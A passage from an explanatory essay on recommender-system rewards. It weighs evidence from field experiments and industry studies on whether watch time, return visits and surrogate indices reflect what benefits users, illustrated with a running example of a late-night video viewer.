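and offers the item with the highest result. Anwar and colleagues prove that this one-step rule, which they call locally greedy, is optimal over any number of rounds if the platform knows everything except which outside option the person has at the moment. The proof is by induction. If a plan begins with some other item, they show that swapping in the greedy choice never lowers the total.

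Looking one step ahead is enough in this model because the only change between rounds is that watched items drop out. Dana's tastes and habits stay the same. The theorem can therefore guide the choice of tonight's programme for someone with fixed tastes, but it doesn't cover breaking a habit, where the benefit may come only later, as in Dana's ten weeks of wind-down.

The researchers tested the method on 1,000 simulated users and 250 items. It gave users more enrichment than recommending by clicks, ratings, enrichment alone or temptation alone, even when it had to estimate the values from past data. Recommending by clicks did better than recommending by ratings when the outside options were more tempting and less enriching than the platform's items, because it kept users away from those worse options. But it kept users from better options when the platform's items were more tempting and less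 enriching than the alternatives.

These simulated users behave as the model assumes, so the results show only that the method works if the model is right. A second test used MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. MovieLens doesn't record which films people saw recommended and passed over, so the researchers simulated those choices. They also assumed that temptation doesn't affect the ratings, then treated the values they had estimated as the truth and simulated 50 more rounds of viewing. Their method again performed best, but no real people chose from its recommendations in either test.

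Anwar and colleagues note that their model suits services where people pick a title, such as Netflix, better than feeds where seeing an item is almost the same as consuming it. The two-selves model probably fits Dana's late-night clips better.

### How much use do people not want?

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports a randomised experiment to find out how far real behaviour departs from the assumption that people's choices show what they value. In 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Their use averaged 153 minutes a day at the start.

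For three weeks, the researchers paid one randomly chosen group the equivalent of $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps. The group's use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, compared with the control group. After the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. This is what habit formation predicts, since using something less now makes it less appealing later.

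Another randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app on their phones, with any change taking effect the next day. Although nobody paid them to set limits, their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Someone who already spends her time as she wishes has no reason to restrict her use tomorrow, so Allcott and colleagues take this as evidence of self-control problems.

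Their best-known figure is that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The experiment didn't measure this directly. In the first three weeks the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day, and the researchers assume that this is the whole immediate effect of temptation. They then add the effect of habit. In their estimates, each minute of steady daily use leads to about 0.49 minutes of further use through habit, so removing temptation for good would reduce use by

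24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

Habit roughly doubles the effect of temptation. The calculation assumes that demand for the apps is linear and that habits fade at a constant rate. It also treats the limits as a complete cure for temptation, which probably makes the estimate too low, since people often overrode them. Most of the alternative versions the researchers tried gave larger effects. But their model predicts that the effect of the limits should grow as habits weaken, and in the experiment it shrank slightly. About half of the time the limits saved went to other apps on the same phone. The 48 minutes, unlike the measured 22, is an extrapolation and could be well off.

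The results may also depend on who took part and when. Participants responded to advertisements on Facebook and Instagram during the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting limits. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) return to the experiment in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief, and add that short video has grown dramatically since then. They also stress how much people differ. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Even on the same app, watch time could be a good proxy for people in the first group and a bad one for people in the second.

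The benefits of cutting down were small. The bonus raised an index of subjective well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better and were less distracted. Neither treatment had a statistically significant effect on happiness or life satisfaction. But both groups reported losing less sleep to their phones, which is the outcome Dana cares about.

Overuse doesn't mean that people would be better off without the apps. The brief estimates the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across American users, while estimates of the benefit to users of a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. This supports revealed preference as a rough guide to whether a product is worth having. Revealed preference is less useful for choosing a reward, because a recommender that maximises watch time mostly adds minutes at the margin. In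 the experiment, people gave up 39% of their use for $2.50 an hour, so those minutes can't have been worth much to them.

### Newer evidence from short video

No one seems to have independently replicated the experiment, but a different kind of study supports its main conclusion. In *Just One More Clip*, Bao (2025) analysed records from an American platform for short dramas. The series studied has 80 episodes of about a minute each, which viewers buy tokens to unlock. The smallest package costs $4.99 and covers about eight episodes, at 62 cents each. The largest costs $29.99 and covers the whole series, at 37 cents an episode. Bao reasons that someone who keeps buying the smallest package must keep expecting to stop soon. On this reading, paying viewers meant to watch for 28 minutes but watched for 51, or 82% longer.

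A cautious viewer might also buy a small package first to see whether the series is good. Bao (2026), in slides for *Just One More Clip*, tests this by calculating what people would have saved if they had bought the $9.99 package instead of their first small one in each stretch of the series. Before episode 40, the larger package would have cost them more on average, so buying small was reasonable. Between episodes 40 and 70, when viewers surely knew whether they liked the series, the larger package would have saved them between 20 cents and $2.62. That is good evidence of a self-control problem, but it comes from only 254 purchases, compared with 1,140 between episodes 10 and 40. The 82% figure may be too high because it is based on the assumption that every small purchase was a sincere plan to stop.

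Bao attributes the overuse to temptation that lasts longer than a clip. Suppose each minute of video is worth 5 cents less to Dana than sleep, but the next three minutes always look 10 cents a minute better than they are. A one-minute clip looks worth −5 + 10 = 5 cents, so she watches it, and then the next one looks just as good. A 12-minute video looks worth −60 + 30 = −30 cents, so she never starts it. This would explain how she can watch sixty clips in an evening when she would have refused an hour-long video. It also suggests that a playlist of fixed length would help if she had to choose the whole playlist at once.

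The estimate of how long temptation lasts is still changing. The average was 6.6 minutes in the 2025 draft and is 11.2 minutes in a newer abstract, which appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026). The estimated net benefit of the series to the average user also changed, from a gain of 21 cents in the 2025 draft to a loss of 25 cents in the slides, which use a model where viewers learn how much they like the series. The 82% figure has barely changed. Bao also extrapolates to TikTok and gets a loss of $10.2 billion a month, but this is labelled a "fun exercise" in the slides, and people who pay for serial dramas may be unlike most TikTok users.

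According to the slides, removing the smallest package would leave the average user 46 cents better off and reduce the platform's profit per user from $5.32 to $4.01. A five-minute break whenever someone buys tokens would be worth 18 cents to the user and reduce profit to $4.61. If these simulations are roughly right, a company that learned from revenue or minutes would have little reason to look for either change.

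None of this isolates the recommender's effect, since everyone who watches the drama sees the same episodes in the same order. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) describes an experiment that comes closer, in which researchers paid some users of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, to switch off personalised recommendations for four weeks, and paid others to stop using the app. Those who switched off personalisation used Douyin less afterwards and reported working or studying more efficiently. Those who stopped completely went back to their usual level of use, and their mental health was worse. This suggests that the personalised feed sustained part of the habit. But the app may have become dull without personalisation, and people may have learned to expect less from it.

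### Who decides that a choice is a mistake?

A defender of revealed preference can object that these researchers have taken sides. At noon Dana wants to go to bed early, but at 11:40 p.m. she wants to watch another clip. Only at 11:40 does she know how tired she is and how good the clips are, so the defender can ask why her noon preference should take priority. Kleinberg and colleagues state openly that they treat the long-run self's preferences as the person's actual ones, which is an assumption that can't be inferred from the data.

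Anwar and colleagues reply that every recommender has to serve one self or the other. They suggest letting people choose at the start between their system and one based on engagement, and predict that people would always choose theirs. Their model guarantees this, because it assumes that the self that chooses in advance is the one that cares about enrichment.

The demand for limits is better evidence because the judgement comes from the users. In the 2020 experiment, 78% of the people who could set limits still had limits in the final weeks that would have restricted their earlier use. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. They could switch the limits off permanently, but only about 4% did. By the final weeks, their own limits had cut them off many times, so they knew what they were agreeing to. This makes the objection that the planner doesn't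 know what the evening is like much weaker.

People sometimes accept such restrictions because they are confused or want to please the experimenter. Allcott and colleagues respond that their participants kept resetting and using the limits for 12 weeks. They add that the participants who used the limits most also tended to report more addiction and a stronger wish to cut down. A second measure, based on how much people valued the bonus, suggested even larger self-control problems.

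I would not conclude from this that the planner is always right.

The limits people set would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day, but use fell by only 22 minutes, mainly because they kept granting themselves more time. Some of those extensions were probably lapses, and others may have been sensible exceptions, such as a long message from a friend. In the survey at the start of the experiment, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount. Nobody has shown that these participants' choices were mistakes.

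The 2026 brief distinguishes addictive features from engaging ones without judging individual choices. A feature is addictive if people choosing in advance would prefer not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. It is merely engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time in future. Both kinds raise watch time, so an app that learns from watch time will adopt both. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest telling them apart by observing how people use self-control tools. If more users add breaks to their feeds as the platform gets better at holding their attention, they probably didn't want the extra minutes.

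## Retention: does coming back mean the product helped?

The argument for rewarding retention instead of clicks or minutes is that coming back to an app takes more of a decision than continuing to use it. When Dana is watching clips at 11:40 p.m., the next one starts before she has thought about it. By the time she opens the app again the next evening, she has been away for most of a day, knows how tired she was at work, and has other things she could do. If the app were leaving her worse off, this would be the time to stay away.

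Retention works as a proxy for wellbeing only if people cut back when a product stops being worth their time. In the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues, they don't cut back at all until they quit. Return visits would give an earlier warning if people came back gradually less often as the product got worse.

### What the timing of visits can show

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose a model with this property. Psychologists often call quick, impulsive thinking System 1 and slow, deliberate thinking System 2, and in the model both can bring a person back. A moreish session has a strong pull that soon fades, while a useful session has a pull that lasts longer. The rate at which someone opens the app at time t is

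λ(t) = μ + Σ [ α₁β₁ exp(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂ exp(−β₂(t − t′)) ]

where the sum runs over her earlier sessions and t′ is the time of each one.

- μ is the rate at which she would open the app anyway.
- α₁ and α₂ are the average numbers of further visits that a session sets off through impulse and through usefulness.
- β₁ and β₂ are the speeds at which these two effects fade. The model assumes that β₁ is larger.

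Suppose time is in days, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. One evening the app shows Dana its most clickable videos, with α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.1. On another evening it helps her fix her dripping tap, with α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.4. Each evening directly sets off half an extra visit on average, so a company that only counted visits would rate them equally. But right after the clickable evening, her rate of opening the app rises by 1.7 visits a day, compared with 0.8 after the useful one. After about 11 hours the useful evening has the larger effect, and after two days its effect is nearly four times as large.

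The app can use many such evenings to estimate separately what tempts Dana back and what she finds useful, and then base its recommendations on what she finds useful. Agarwal and colleagues prove that both profiles can be recovered from enough data on visit times and session contents, provided the effects of temptation and usefulness fade at different speeds. The proof also assumes that what the app shows doesn't depend on when the person visited before. Real recommenders would break this assumption because they change what they show after almost every visit.

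The researchers tested the method only on simulated users who behaved as the model assumes. When the two profiles conflicted even slightly, recommending by engagement was about half as useful to the user as their method. The amount of data the method needs could be a problem, though. One experiment used 1,024 batches of 1,000 visits, all from a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to make that many visits. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from people who behave alike, but a platform would have to be able to identify them.

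A more basic difficulty is that the estimates of both profiles were very poor when the two effects faded at the same speed. Dana's habit brings her back night after night, so its effect may not fade quickly, and the model could easily misclassify it as usefulness. The researchers say they don't model long-term addictive behaviour. They also warn against simply maximising daily users, since a platform could do that by making sessions so moreish that people came back on impulse alone.

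### From later visits to a training reward

The most direct reward based on return visits would be 1 if a person starts visiting more often and 0 otherwise. Yuyan Wang and colleagues found in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* that this change happens too rarely and too slowly to be a practical training signal. They studied 2 million people who seldom visited a large recommendation platform. Five months later, about 2.3% had become frequent visitors. When the researchers extended the period to ten months, the change took 15 weeks on average.

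They therefore looked for earlier behaviour that predicted it. For each person they measured, among other things, how varied their viewing was, how often they repeated items, how much of each item they finished and how soon they returned to particular pages. They then trained a model on four weeks of this behaviour. Given one person who later became a frequent visitor and one who didn't, the model gave the first a higher score 69% of the time, where guessing would manage 50%. Within groups of people who had consumed similar numbers of items, the figure was only 57% to 63%. (The next section sets out when an early signal can safely replace a later outcome.)

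Two signals stood out in most of these groups. The first was variety, which the researchers measured by entropy,

D = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of a person's consumption over two weeks that falls on topic i. D is 0 if everything is on one topic and grows as consumption spreads over more of them. When someone consumes a recommended item, the system now receives

new reward = old reward × exp[5 × (D after − D before)]

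Suppose a light user has watched 15 comedy clips and 5 cookery clips in the past fortnight. A gardening clip raises D from 0.56 to 0.73, which multiplies its reward by about 2.3. Another comedy clip lowers D slightly and multiplies its reward by 0.93. If Dana had watched 840 clips in the same proportions, the gardening clip would raise the reward by only about 4%, because one clip hardly changes her mix. The bonus therefore has the largest effect on people who watch little, and barely interrupts a heavy user's routine.

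The second signal was the time between visits to the homepage. If someone consumes a recommended item and is back on the homepage within a set time, and then properly watches or reads something, the system receives

new reward = old reward × (1 + 10)

so this recommendation counts eleven times as much as one without a prompt return.

In live tests, the variety reward raised both a measure of overall enjoyment and a proxy for long-term visiting, and the effects grew during the experiment. The homepage reward also raised visiting, mainly among people who had rarely visited before. These tests are much stronger evidence than the original correlations, because people who later become frequent visitors may differ from others in ways that recommendations can't change.

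The tests don't show why people came back. Yuyan Wang and colleagues treat more frequent visits as a sign of a better experience: "we imagine users will return to the platform more often" as it improves. But in Agarwal and colleagues' model, very quick returns indicate impulse. Yuyan Wang and colleagues don't disclose the time limit for the homepage reward. If it is several days, the reward could favour useful recommendations. If it is an hour, the reward for the 11:50 clip would be multiplied by eleven when Dana put the phone down at 11:50 and picked it up again at 12:10.

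### Podcasts, pins and films

Spotify's podcast system rewards returning to a particular show instead of to the whole app. The older system recommended the show that a listener was most likely to try. Maystre and colleagues rank each unfamiliar show by

(chance she tries it) × (1 + number of days she is expected to return to it)

and count returns over about 60 days. A show with a 10% chance of a first listen and two expected return days scores 0.30. One with a 5% chance and 12 expected return days scores 0.65, so the system recommends it even though she will probably ignore it.

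For shows the listener already knows, the full formula counts only the listening that a recommendation causes. Someone who plays the same news podcast every morning will probably play it tomorrow without a recommendation, so recommending it scores low. Meta (2022) applied similar reasoning to Instagram notifications. It prioritised those most likely to change what a person did, which let it send substantially fewer with no decline in engagement.

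In Spotify's first test, listeners in 12 markets received a single podcast recommendation on the home screen. Among those whose recommendation could differ between the systems, fewer tried the show under the new system. Over the next 60 days, however, they spent 81% more time with the recommended show on average, and listened to it on 32% more days. The second test lasted nine weeks and changed a whole row of recommendations. By the eighth week, total podcast listening was 1.7% higher. The number of people who found a lasting new show, defined as one they had played on at least three days and for at least two hours, rose by 5.4%.

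Total listening rose, so the new shows didn't merely replace other podcasts, though they may have replaced music, reading or sleep. Maystre and colleagues describe the system as improving long-term satisfaction, but the outcomes they report are days and minutes of listening. Counting returns to a chosen show is probably safer than counting returns to an endless feed, because an episode ends and the listener has to pick another. But this measure would still reward a show that someone plays every night to put off going to bed.

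Pinterest, where people browse and save images, also looked for early signals. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* describes a study of users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% became active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. After the engineers adjusted for how many images people saw, saving images and exploring a subject in depth predicted this change, while light browsing across many subjects predicted the opposite.

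Pinterest's ranking system now earns extra reward when a recommendation leads to saves, downloads or screenshots later in the session, or gets someone interested in a new kind of content. Rewarding these later actions raised the number of weekly users by about 0.1%. The system also loses reward when someone opens an image and leaves it almost at once. The first version set the limit at one second for everyone. Early results for the home feed improved on average, but longer measurement showed that less active users were coming back less often. Pinterest shortened the limit to half a second for them, and a month-long test then showed positive trends in both groups.

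The same engineers found that the median gap before people came back was about 2.7 hours shorter after sessions of more than 20 minutes than after shorter ones. They think deeper use leads to longer sessions, which in turn lead to retention. But people with a strong habit also have long sessions and come back soon, so this correlation can't show which explanation is right. The engineers call a series of related images a "rabbit hole", and the system earns reward for extending it.

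Li and colleagues train a model to predict what Netflix members will watch, giving some plays more weight than others. The weights come from separate reward models, which estimate which viewing tends to go with returning to the service or exploring more of the catalogue. Failing to predict a play with twice the weight counts twice as much during training. Without such weights, they warn, the system might favour binge-watching over discovery. Reinforcement learning gave further gains in preliminary experiments, but training it required too many resources for the current system.

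### When early use and later use disagree

Rewarding longer-term use matters most when a change raises engagement at first and lowers it later, or the reverse. Sigerson and colleagues' review of industry practice includes four clear cases.

| What the company did | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only its most relevant notifications | People spent less time on Facebook | After a year, they spent more |
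| Facebook removed some quality signals, including one against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group | After a month, activity was higher by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions | After two years, activity was lower |
| YouTube demoted tabloid-like videos and others it considered "trashy" | Watch time had fallen 0.5% by the third week | By the third month, it was higher than in a comparison group |
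| Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant | People put more effort into refining their searches to finish the same task | They came back less often |

In all four cases, the worse product looked better in the early numbers. When Bing shows bad results, people search again, which looks like more engagement that day, and they lose confidence in the search engine only over time. In the notifications test, Facebook lost visits that the extra notifications had been prompting, while the benefits of fewer interruptions took months to appear. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) quotes Facebook's analysts, who wrote that "it just took a long time for user behavior to shift".

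In the invented table of rewards for Dana, a small change in her chance of returning was enough to make the helpful option win. The four cases suggest that this can happen with real users, perhaps because misleading headlines, irrelevant notifications and bad search results are annoyances that people notice, can blame on the product and can escape by using it less. People can find that Facebook has become tiresome without understanding its ranking system. None of the four cases involved people trying to break a habit, who have a reason to leave but find leaving harder.

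Such reversals appear to be rare. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe thought the public literature overstates how common they are because they make better stories. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the company would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months. Researchers at Microsoft couldn't find any experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

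This evidence is incomplete because slow reversals are hard to find. Facebook's group with fewer quality signals was still more active after a month, and a company that ended the test then would have recorded a success. Companies also tend to stop experiments with large early effects, good or bad, so the experiments that continue aren't a fair sample. According to the workshop, a change in ranking on social media typically takes about a month to show half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the same fraction of the remaining effect appears each day, a one-week test would show only about 15% of the total.

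Even where early and late results agree, both measure only use. If a change makes people use an app more after two weeks and still more after two months, the first result predicted the second well, but neither result shows whether the extra use did them any good. Most of the industry evidence concerns whether a company can predict retention, which is a separate question from whether retention is worth maximising.

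### What else brings people back

People can return to an app more often even when what they find there is no better. Sigerson and colleagues mention a Pinterest experiment with badges, the small marks on an app's icon that signal something new. Badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. Some of those visitors may have been glad of the reminder. But if Dana's app learned from return visits and could control its own badge, it could learn to light it up at half past nine every night.

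The most direct way to find out what people gain from coming back to a product is to keep some of them off it for a while. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited about 2,700 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections and paid a randomly chosen group about $100 each to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. This freed about an hour a day, and the people who deactivated spent more time watching television alone and more time with friends and family. An index of their subjective well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, which would be less than a fifth of a point on a ten-point scale with a standard deviation of 2 points. But they also knew less about the news.

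Several weeks after the trial, when nobody was paying them to stay away any longer, the people who had taken the break were using Facebook's phone app about 22% less than the control group. They also put a lower price on access to Facebook after the break than the control group did. Some of their earlier visits had probably come from habit, or from a mistaken idea of what life without Facebook would be like. A recommender that learned from retention would have treated the break and the lower use that followed as a failure.

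After a month without Facebook, people knew what they were and weren't missing, and they still resumed most of their earlier use. They had also wanted to be paid for leaving. Both facts count in favour of retention as a measure of benefit, and the trial doesn't show that Facebook was worthless to them. But it does suggest that about the last fifth of their use did them little good. A system that maximises retention works mostly on visits like those, since it can't do much about the ones people would make anyway.

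*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found smaller effects in a much larger sample of about 20,000 Facebook users and 16,000 Instagram users. One group stayed off the platform for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, while the control group stayed off for only the first of those weeks. The longer break improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users.

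Small average effects can hide larger ones in both directions. An exploratory analysis suggested that people over 35 accounted for the Facebook effect and women under 25 for the Instagram effect. Participants in both trials also knew that they had left the platform, and some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. Both trials took place just before an election, when a political feed might be unusually unpleasant. The trials don't support the idea that more visits mean more well-being, though they don't show that everyone who keeps returning to social media is making a mistake.

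### Staying because everyone else does

People can also have good reasons to return to a product they wish didn't exist. Suppose Dana's friends make weekend plans in the comments under the videos they share on an app. She is right to open it each evening while the others are there, because she would miss the plans if she left alone. But if they all left together, they would go back to texting each other and might be happier.

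In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts while others kept theirs. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, so by the usual standards of economics, both products look valuable. The researchers then asked about a deactivation that included the other students. The average user was willing to pay for that, $28 for TikTok and $10 for Instagram.

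The change of sign matters more than the exact amounts, which come from one group of young people and might differ for a service such as messaging. Part of what keeps these users on the platform is what they would miss if they left while others stayed. A retention reward counts visits made for this reason in the product's favour. It could even teach a system to increase what users would miss, for example by showing Dana posts from her friends that disappear before morning. Measuring her visits more accurately wouldn't reveal the problem, because she would visit just as often if she loved the app.

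A collective trap differs from a habit because Dana can be caught in one without a self-control problem or any change in her considered preferences. This also limits what a recommender can do about it. An app that learned to help Dana leave might make her lonelier unless her friends left too. Letting the group arrange its weekends without opening the feed might be more useful.

### A simulation of who stays

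Experiments rarely last long enough to show how a habit and a recommender develop together. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, study this with simulated users. Each user values an action by

Q = βQ_plan + (1 − β)Q_habit

where Q_plan comes from thinking ahead about consequences, Q_habit comes from the rewards that the action has brought in the past, and β sets the balance between them. A short session on the platform can drift into a long one, and long sessions can have harmful aftereffects. A user who relies mainly on Q_habit is slow to connect the harm with the decision to open the app.

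In one simulation, a recommender earned a point whenever a user accepted its suggestion and lost one whenever they refused. Most users who found most of the content addictive ended up choosing it too often. Those who found most of it unaddictive gradually left the platform for healthier activities, so the platform was harming most of the people who stayed. If a company trained its next policy on return visits in this simulation, harmed users would supply a growing share of its examples of success.

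Livella and colleagues then added a second module that earned points when users avoided content and lost them when sessions went on too long. This reduced addictive behaviour, but over time many users left entirely. Results improved when the module that promoted use learned more slowly, and improved further when both modules learned from every interaction. More users then settled into a mix of short sessions and other activities.

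The simulation can't show how common this is, because the researchers chose how addictive the content was and how harmful long sessions were. The simulated users also have no friends on the platform to keep them there. But the simulation shows how retention can select for harm even when every individual visit looks like a healthy one.

A company could get better evidence from the visits people make after a real break. Suppose Dana's app switched off its badges and notifications for a random group of willing users and offered them a month away. Those who came back would be acting less from habit, and the drop in their use would roughly measure how much of their earlier use had depended on prompts and routine. The 22% drop after the Facebook trial is one such measure. The test wouldn't detect a collective trap, since Dana's friends would still be on the app when she returned, and it would be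 far too slow to score individual recommendations. The company could still use it to judge how far to trust its retention numbers before training a system to raise them.

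## Surrogate indices: predicting the long run from early signals

Pinterest's engineers looked for early behaviour that predicted later visits and then rewarded it. A surrogate index combines several such signals to predict a later outcome, which doesn't have to be visits. If the makers of Dana's app had once asked a few thousand users how well they were sleeping after six months, they could build an index that predicts sleep. Unlike engagement or retention, this proxy could be based on the target outcome itself. But an early signal can predict an outcome well and still mislead people who act on it, as doctors discovered in the 1980s.

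### A drug that improved the wrong number

People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether these drugs saved lives. The researchers admitted only patients whose extra beats had already become less frequent on one of the drugs, then randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

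The extra beats were the surrogate, an early measurement that doctors used to infer an effect on a later outcome. The trial is a well-known example of the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and better surrogate values are associated with better outcomes, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

In 1989, the year the trial's first results appeared, the biostatistician Ross Prentice published a condition for a trustworthy surrogate. Once we know the surrogate, also knowing who received the treatment should not improve our prediction of the outcome. Extra beats failed this test because patients on the drugs were more likely to die than patients on a placebo with the same number of extra beats. The drugs could also set off fatal rhythms, which could not be detected by counting extra beats.

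### Combining early signals

A single surrogate rarely captures everything a treatment does. Smaller school classes, for example, may raise pupils' later earnings partly through social skills that test scores don't measure. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several early measurements. Their method needs two sets of data. One comes from a new experiment, which records who received the treatment and what happened early on. The other comes from past records, which contain the same early measurements and the long-run outcome. The index is

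E[Y | S, X]

which is the average long-run outcome Y among past people with early measurements S and background characteristics X. The analyst calculates it for everyone in the new experiment. The estimated long-run effect is the average index in the treatment group minus the average in the control group.

To use invented numbers, suppose past users of Dana's app rated their sleep from 0 to 10 after six months. Each night they closed the app by eleven in the first week was associated with a rating 0.3 points higher, and each extra minute a night of watching in bed with a rating 0.01 points lower. The company offers the short playlist to a random half of its new users for a week. Those users close the app by eleven on two more nights than the control group and watch in bed for 20 fewer minutes a night. The index predicts that after six months their sleep ratings will be (2 × 0.3) + (20 × 0.01)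 = 0.8 points higher than the control group's.

This prediction is right if three assumptions hold.

- Assignment is random, at least among people with the same background characteristics. The company can guarantee this by running a proper experiment.
- The early measurements carry the whole effect, which is Prentice's condition. The playlist must not affect later sleep in any way that the first week's data miss. There must also be no hidden cause that affects both the early measurements and later sleep.
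- The relation between early measurements and outcome is the same in the past records and the new experiment. Athey and colleagues call this comparability.

Neither dataset records both the treatment and the long-run outcome, so the data can't show whether the last two assumptions hold. Athey and colleagues prove that if Prentice's condition might fail and the outcome has no upper or lower limit, the data are consistent with a long-run effect of any size, in either direction.

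Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside, researchers had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Employment records showed that the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points over nine years. Athey and colleagues set these results aside and built an index from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. Its early measurements were employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first six quarters. Applied to the same six quarters in Riverside, the index gave an estimate close to the true effect, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the estimate from the full nine years. The index can be more precise than the real outcome because it leaves out later events unrelated to the programme, such as a factory closing in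 year seven.

The test was easier than the problem most companies face. The outcome was an average over 36 quarters that included the first six, so the early data already covered a sixth of it. The other three counties had also run versions of the same programme, so the past records included people who had received similar help. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, tried the harder task of predicting the same programme's effect on employment in the ninth year alone. Extending the average effect from the first eight years gave an estimate outside the 95% confidence interval for the true effect. An index came closer, and it improved as they increased the early data from four years to eight.

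A broader test suggests that moderate errors are normal. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) compared surrogate indices with the true long-run results of nine randomised trials in development economics. The indices underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, probably in part because some important early measurements were missing. Indices that predicted the outcome more accurately didn't seem to have less bias. An error of 0.05 standard deviations would matter a great deal for wellbeing, since it is more than half the benefit people got from four weeks away from Facebook.

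### How free time can fool an index

Suppose half of an app's users have a lot of free time. They open the app on 5 days a week, and six months later they rate their lives at 6 out of 10. The other half have little free time. They open the app on 2 days a week and later rate their lives at 3. The company doesn't record free time. It fits a line to its past users' data and finds that each extra active day per week goes with one extra point on the life rating.

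It then tests a feature that adds one active day for everyone and lowers everyone's later rating by half a point.

| Users | Active days | Rating the index predicts | True later rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little free time, without the feature | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Little free time, with the feature | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Much free time, without the feature | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Much free time, with the feature | 6 | 7 | 5.5 |

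The index predicts a gain of 1 point, but users lose 0.5. This is the surrogate paradox again, since the feature raises active days and active days correlate with better ratings, but the feature leaves people worse off.

The company assigned the feature at random, so the first assumption held. Prentice's condition failed. The index predicts a rating of 4 for users with 3 active days, but those who reached 3 days because of the feature give 2.5. One possible reason is that an extra day in the app is bad for people, and free time had hidden this in the past records. Another is that the feature harms people in a way that active days don't reflect, such as by keeping them up later on days they would have used the app anyway. Comparability failed too, because active days no longer predict ratings as they did before the feature.

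Recording free time would reveal the problem but not solve it. Within each group, every past user had the same number of active days, so the company would find that it had no evidence about the effect of an extra active day.

Netflix researchers consider this kind of confounding extremely common. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) points out that people with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions, so an index based on viewing will tend to overestimate the benefit of anything that increases viewing. The index can also get the sign of the effect wrong when a change affects people differently. If a change leads 900 loyal members to watch an hour more a week and 100 wavering members to watch ten minutes less, average viewing rises by 53 minutes. But retention falls, because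 the loyal members would have stayed anyway and some of the wavering ones now cancel.

### Choosing discounts at The Boston Globe

In these examples, the index only estimates the effect of a single change. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) uses an index to train a policy. *The Boston Globe* wanted to know which digital subscribers it should offer a discount in order to earn the most from them over three years.

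The first experiment, in August 2018, covered about 45,000 subscribers. The newspaper cut the price from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks for 806 of them, chosen at random but with a higher chance for those who seemed likely to cancel. After six months, the researchers recorded what each subscriber had paid and how many articles they had read in each of 20 sections of the website. They used older records to predict three-year revenue from these numbers. The policy they trained on the predictions would have offered the discount to 21% of subscribers.

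The second experiment, in July 2019, covered about 95,000 subscribers and added five offers, including a $20 gift card and an email that simply said thank you. This time the learned policy assigned roughly a quarter of subscribers to each of four options: the thank-you email, the smallest discount, the second-smallest discount and no action. It almost never assigned the gift card or the larger discounts.

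To check the index against actual revenue, the researchers trained a second policy on 18 months of revenue from the first experiment. The policy based on the six-month index earned $8 less per subscriber than this second policy, with a 95% confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more. The two policies made the same choice for 72% of subscribers. A policy trained on revenue from the first few months did not do detectably better than offering no discounts at all. This is plausible because a discount costs money immediately and pays off only if it stops someone from leaving later.

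The index also failed when it used only the first month. The discount lasted eight weeks, so in that month nobody had to decide whether to stay at full price. A company testing the playlist on Dana would face a similar problem, since she later rates the first week at −2.

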